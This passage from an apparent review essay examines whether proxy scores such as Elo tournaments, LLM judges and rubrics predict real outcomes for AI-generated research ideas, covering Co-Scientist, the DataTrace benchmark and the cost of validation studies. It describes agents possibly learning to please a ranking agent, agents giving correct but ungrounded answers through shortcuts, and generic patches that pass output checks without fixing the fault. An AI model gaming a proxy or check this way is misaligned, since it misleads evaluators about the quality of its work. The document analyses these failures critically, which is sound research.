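The sample is also too small to show that the first scores were useless. For the AI ideas' overall scores, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. Noise in the reviews would also make any real correlation look weaker. If reviewers' idiosyncrasies made up half the variation in each round's average scores, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

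Li and Chen also tested a judge that saw only the text of an idea. In a blind study of 26 pairs, the judge compared a version of the idea that had been carried out with an untested rewrite, and rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs. Letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this. The result shows that rewording an idea can be enough for the judge to rate it above a tested version. Some of the rewrites might have worked better than the tested versions, so ten out of 26 is not an error rate.

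### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents built on the Gemini models, uses a tournament to choose among scientific hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how it works. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and then:

1. A generation agent proposes hypotheses, partly by staging debates with itself.
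2. A reflection agent criticises them, with the help of web searches.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs through a simulated scientific debate, and each result updates their Elo ratings.
4. A meta-review agent gives the other agents a high-level analysis, and the patterns behind wins and losses guide the next hypotheses.
5. An evolution agent rewrites and improves hypotheses, which enter the tournament in turn.

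The team analysed tournaments for 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten equal groups by when they were written. The highest rating in a group and the average of its ten highest ratings both rose from the earliest group to the latest. In a closer look at 15 of the goals, neither measure showed signs of levelling off.

The team takes this rise as a measure of improving quality, but it would also occur if the agents were learning what the ranking agent favours. They could learn this because they receive feedback on which hypotheses won before producing later ones. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising long after the better measure began to fall. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not directly optimise the Elo rating. This makes the problem less likely, but feedback on wins and losses contains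 much of the same information as the rating.

Seven biomedical researchers had written the 15 goals and supplied their own best guesses at solutions. The team entered these guesses in a tournament with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the answers of five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist eventually rated highest. When it refined the experts' guesses, the refined versions rated higher still. All these results come from the same kind of Elo rating, so we can't tell from them whether an outside scientist would agree.

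### Exam questions and expert ratings

The Co-Scientist team also compared Elo ratings with correct answers on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct. This check is useful because confident writing doesn't affect whether an answer matches the key.

The agreement may not carry over to open hypotheses. An exam question has a known answer, and if the judge knows it or can derive it, the judge only has to recognise it. For a new hypothesis about liver disease, the evidence that would settle the question may not exist yet, so the judge has to rely on plausibility, and a false hypothesis can be highly plausible. The evidence from GPQA would be more relevant if the tournament also picked the right answers to questions that the judge could not answer alone.

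In a study closer to Co-Scientist's real use, independent specialists assessed hypotheses for 11 open biomedical problems without knowing which AI system had written each one. They gave Co-Scientist's hypotheses the highest average ratings for novelty and impact, and preferred them overall.

The results are less certain than they look in the charts, because the error bars show the "probable error", which by the usual definition covers the true value only half the time. Bars for 95% confidence would be about three times as long. The study also compared whole systems, so the experts may have liked Co-Scientist for its literature searches or its repeated rewriting. A direct test of the tournament would have experts rate high-Elo and low-Elo hypotheses from the same run.

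### Laboratory tests

Gottweis and colleagues report three tests against laboratory findings:

| Problem | What Co-Scientist proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | Existing drugs and drug combinations to try | Several selectively killed cancer cells in the laboratory, at doses that patients could receive |
| Liver fibrosis, or scarring | New targets for treatment | Some reduced scarring and helped liver cells regenerate in lab-grown human tissue |
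| The spread of certain genetic elements between bacterial species | The elements interact with the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts | The proposal matched an experimental finding that the researchers had not yet published |

These real outcomes are much harder to fake than a rating. They show that the system, together with the scientists using it, can produce hypotheses worth testing. But we can learn little about Elo from them, because experts took part in all three projects. In the leukaemia work, specialists reviewed the drug predictions before laboratory testing, so a good result could be due to the model that proposed the drugs, the tournament that ranked them or the specialists who decided which to test.

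The bacterial case is a cleaner test in one respect, because the finding already existed and no expert could improve the result by choosing a promising experiment. But the researchers picked the question because they knew it had an interesting answer, and a single match can't show how often the system's favoured hypotheses are right.

### The bias from testing only selected items

An invented example shows how hard it is to credit a rating when experts share the decision. Suppose a tournament and a group of experts each sort 400 drug candidates into promising and doubtful, with 100 candidates in every combination. The table gives the share that would work:

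| | Experts favour it | Experts doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| High Elo | 70% | 30% |
| Low Elo | 50% | 10% |

If the laboratory tests only candidates that both the experts and the tournament favour, 70% will succeed. The tournament added only ten percentage points, because the experts alone would have reached 60%. Nobody could work out this gain from the tested candidates, since all of them had high ratings.

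Testing more widely can instead make the rating look less informative than it is. Suppose the laboratory tests every candidate that has either a high Elo rating or the experts' support. Half of the high-Elo candidates will succeed, and so will half of the tested low-Elo candidates, because all of those have the experts' support. The rating will therefore look useless among the tested candidates, even though 50% of high-Elo candidates in the full set succeed and only 30% of low-Elo ones do.

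The remedy is to test some randomly chosen items, including ones the proxy rejects. From a pool of 200 hypotheses, a laboratory could test the ten with the highest ratings and ten drawn at random from the other 190. Counting each random result 19 times and each top-rated result once gives an estimate of how the whole pool would have done. People running the tests shouldn't know which group a hypothesis came from.

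Scientists have reason to avoid this design because it spends half the budget on hypotheses they expect to fail. Twenty tests may also be too few to settle the matter. If six of the top ten hypotheses worked and two of the random ten did, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

### A rating checked against planted faults

A proxy is much easier to check when researchers create the answer themselves. In *DataTrace*, a paper prepared for a 2027 conference, Kwok, Lin and Luo planted faults in working databases and asked AI agents to find the cause of the resulting errors. In one example, an exchange rate that failed to update makes a company's daily revenue come out $3 million too low, without any error message. The researchers know which object they broke and which objects lie between it and the symptom.

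An agent can name the right object without investigating, for example when an error message mentions it. *DataTrace* calls an answer grounded if it is correct and the agent inspected at least half of the objects on the expected path. Seven commercial models each attempted 64 tasks twice. On average they found the right cause 48% of the time, and for a typical model 18% of the correct answers were ungrounded.

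The benchmark also gives each model an Elo-like rating, where a model wins a match against a task by giving a grounded answer. The paper reports that this rating had a perfect rank correlation with "held-out" grounded accuracy and a correlation of −0.25 with the share of correct answers that were ungrounded.

The perfect correlation is much less impressive than it sounds, because the rating is calculated from grounded answers in the first place. The published figures lie almost exactly on a straight line, on which each percentage point of grounded accuracy adds about ten rating points:

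| Model | Grounded accuracy | Rating | Ungrounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.6% | 1588 | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 1532 | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.3% | 1524 | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.8% | 1396 | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.4% | 1340 | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.4% | 1229 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.4% | 1157 | 16.0% |

The weak relation with shortcuts is more informative. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the lowest rating but used shortcuts less often than five of the other six models, so a buyer can't tell from a model's rank how often it uses shortcuts. With only seven models, though, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a moderate relation in either direction. Kwok and colleagues also have a version of the rating for self-play, in which one agent keeps devising new faults for another to find. They leave to later work whether that rating predicts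 success on new tasks, which would be a real test of it.

Three of the models also worked on about 40 real incidents that database users had reported. They ranked in the same order as on the planted faults, but their scores were very different. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 69% correct to 97%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 41% to 5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 20% to zero. The planted faults were therefore a good way to choose the best of the three, but a seriously misleading way to decide whether DeepSeek V4 Flash was good enough for the job.

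Even a check on the final result can pass a repair that leaves the fault in place. On 53 tasks where the fault visibly changed the totals, generic patches, such as filling in missing values or deleting duplicates, restored the expected output 51% of the time but targeted the actual cause only 6% of the time.

Inspecting the evidence is also a proxy, since an agent may open a file and ignore it. In a small pilot, the researchers hid the relevant content when an agent first reached it. Only two of the 17 answers that had been grounded in the ordinary run changed. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere, or may not have needed it.

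### What these checks cost

Si and colleagues describe their study as the first large one of its kind. Earlier studies that tested AI-generated research ideas had each carried out one or two, largely because of the cost. The 43 projects in Si's study took about 4,400 hours of work. At the study's rates of $20 an hour, plus $600 for each finished project and $50 for each review, the payments come to about $123,000, or $2,850 per idea. This excludes computing costs and anything paid to people who dropped out.

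A study designed to validate a proxy would need more ideas, about 85 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between early scores and later results. At the same rates, that would cost around $240,000. The result would apply to only one proxy in one field, and it would soon be out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the ideas in the 2025 study, is now several generations old, and newer models may propose ideas that work better when tested or that only read better.

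### Predicting results before execution

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past research to predict whether an idea will work. They cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) as an example of learning from papers with known results. Such a model could filter ideas before anyone spends 100 hours on them, or supply the reward when training a system to propose better ones.

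This improves on learning from reviewers' opinions, because the training data record what happened. It also improves on learning from publication decisions, as the models that rated ideas in Li's tournament of economics papers did. But published papers are a selected sample. Suppose 30% of ideas work, and researchers publish 80% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. A predictor that always forecast success would then be right about 77% of the time on published ideas and 30% of the time on new ones.

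Asking the model which of two ideas worked better removes this problem, since always forecasting success no longer helps. But the data would still contain few ideas that went so badly that researchers gave up on them, and those are the ones a selector most needs to avoid. A predictor used as a training reward would also be under the same optimization pressure as any other reward model, so its accuracy on past papers would not show how well it judges ideas written to score highly.

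Researchers continue to develop methods that rely on proxy scores without checking them against later outcomes or known answers. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) studied how to choose which AI-generated ideas to improve when the computing budget covers only some of them. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote the ideas, rewrote them and graded them with a rubric. No idea passed the rubric's threshold before rewriting. About 24 distinct ideas per run passed after rewriting with the best method, which favoured ideas unlike those already chosen.

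The rubric gave credit for naming a dataset, a baseline, a measure of success and a plan. A rewrite can add all four to an idea that will never work. Judges from other model families also preferred the rewritten ideas, but they too saw only text. Zhang says the scores can't replace expert review or execution. Executing even 20 of the ideas, half of them rewritten and half left as they were, would give a first indication of whether higher scores predict better results.
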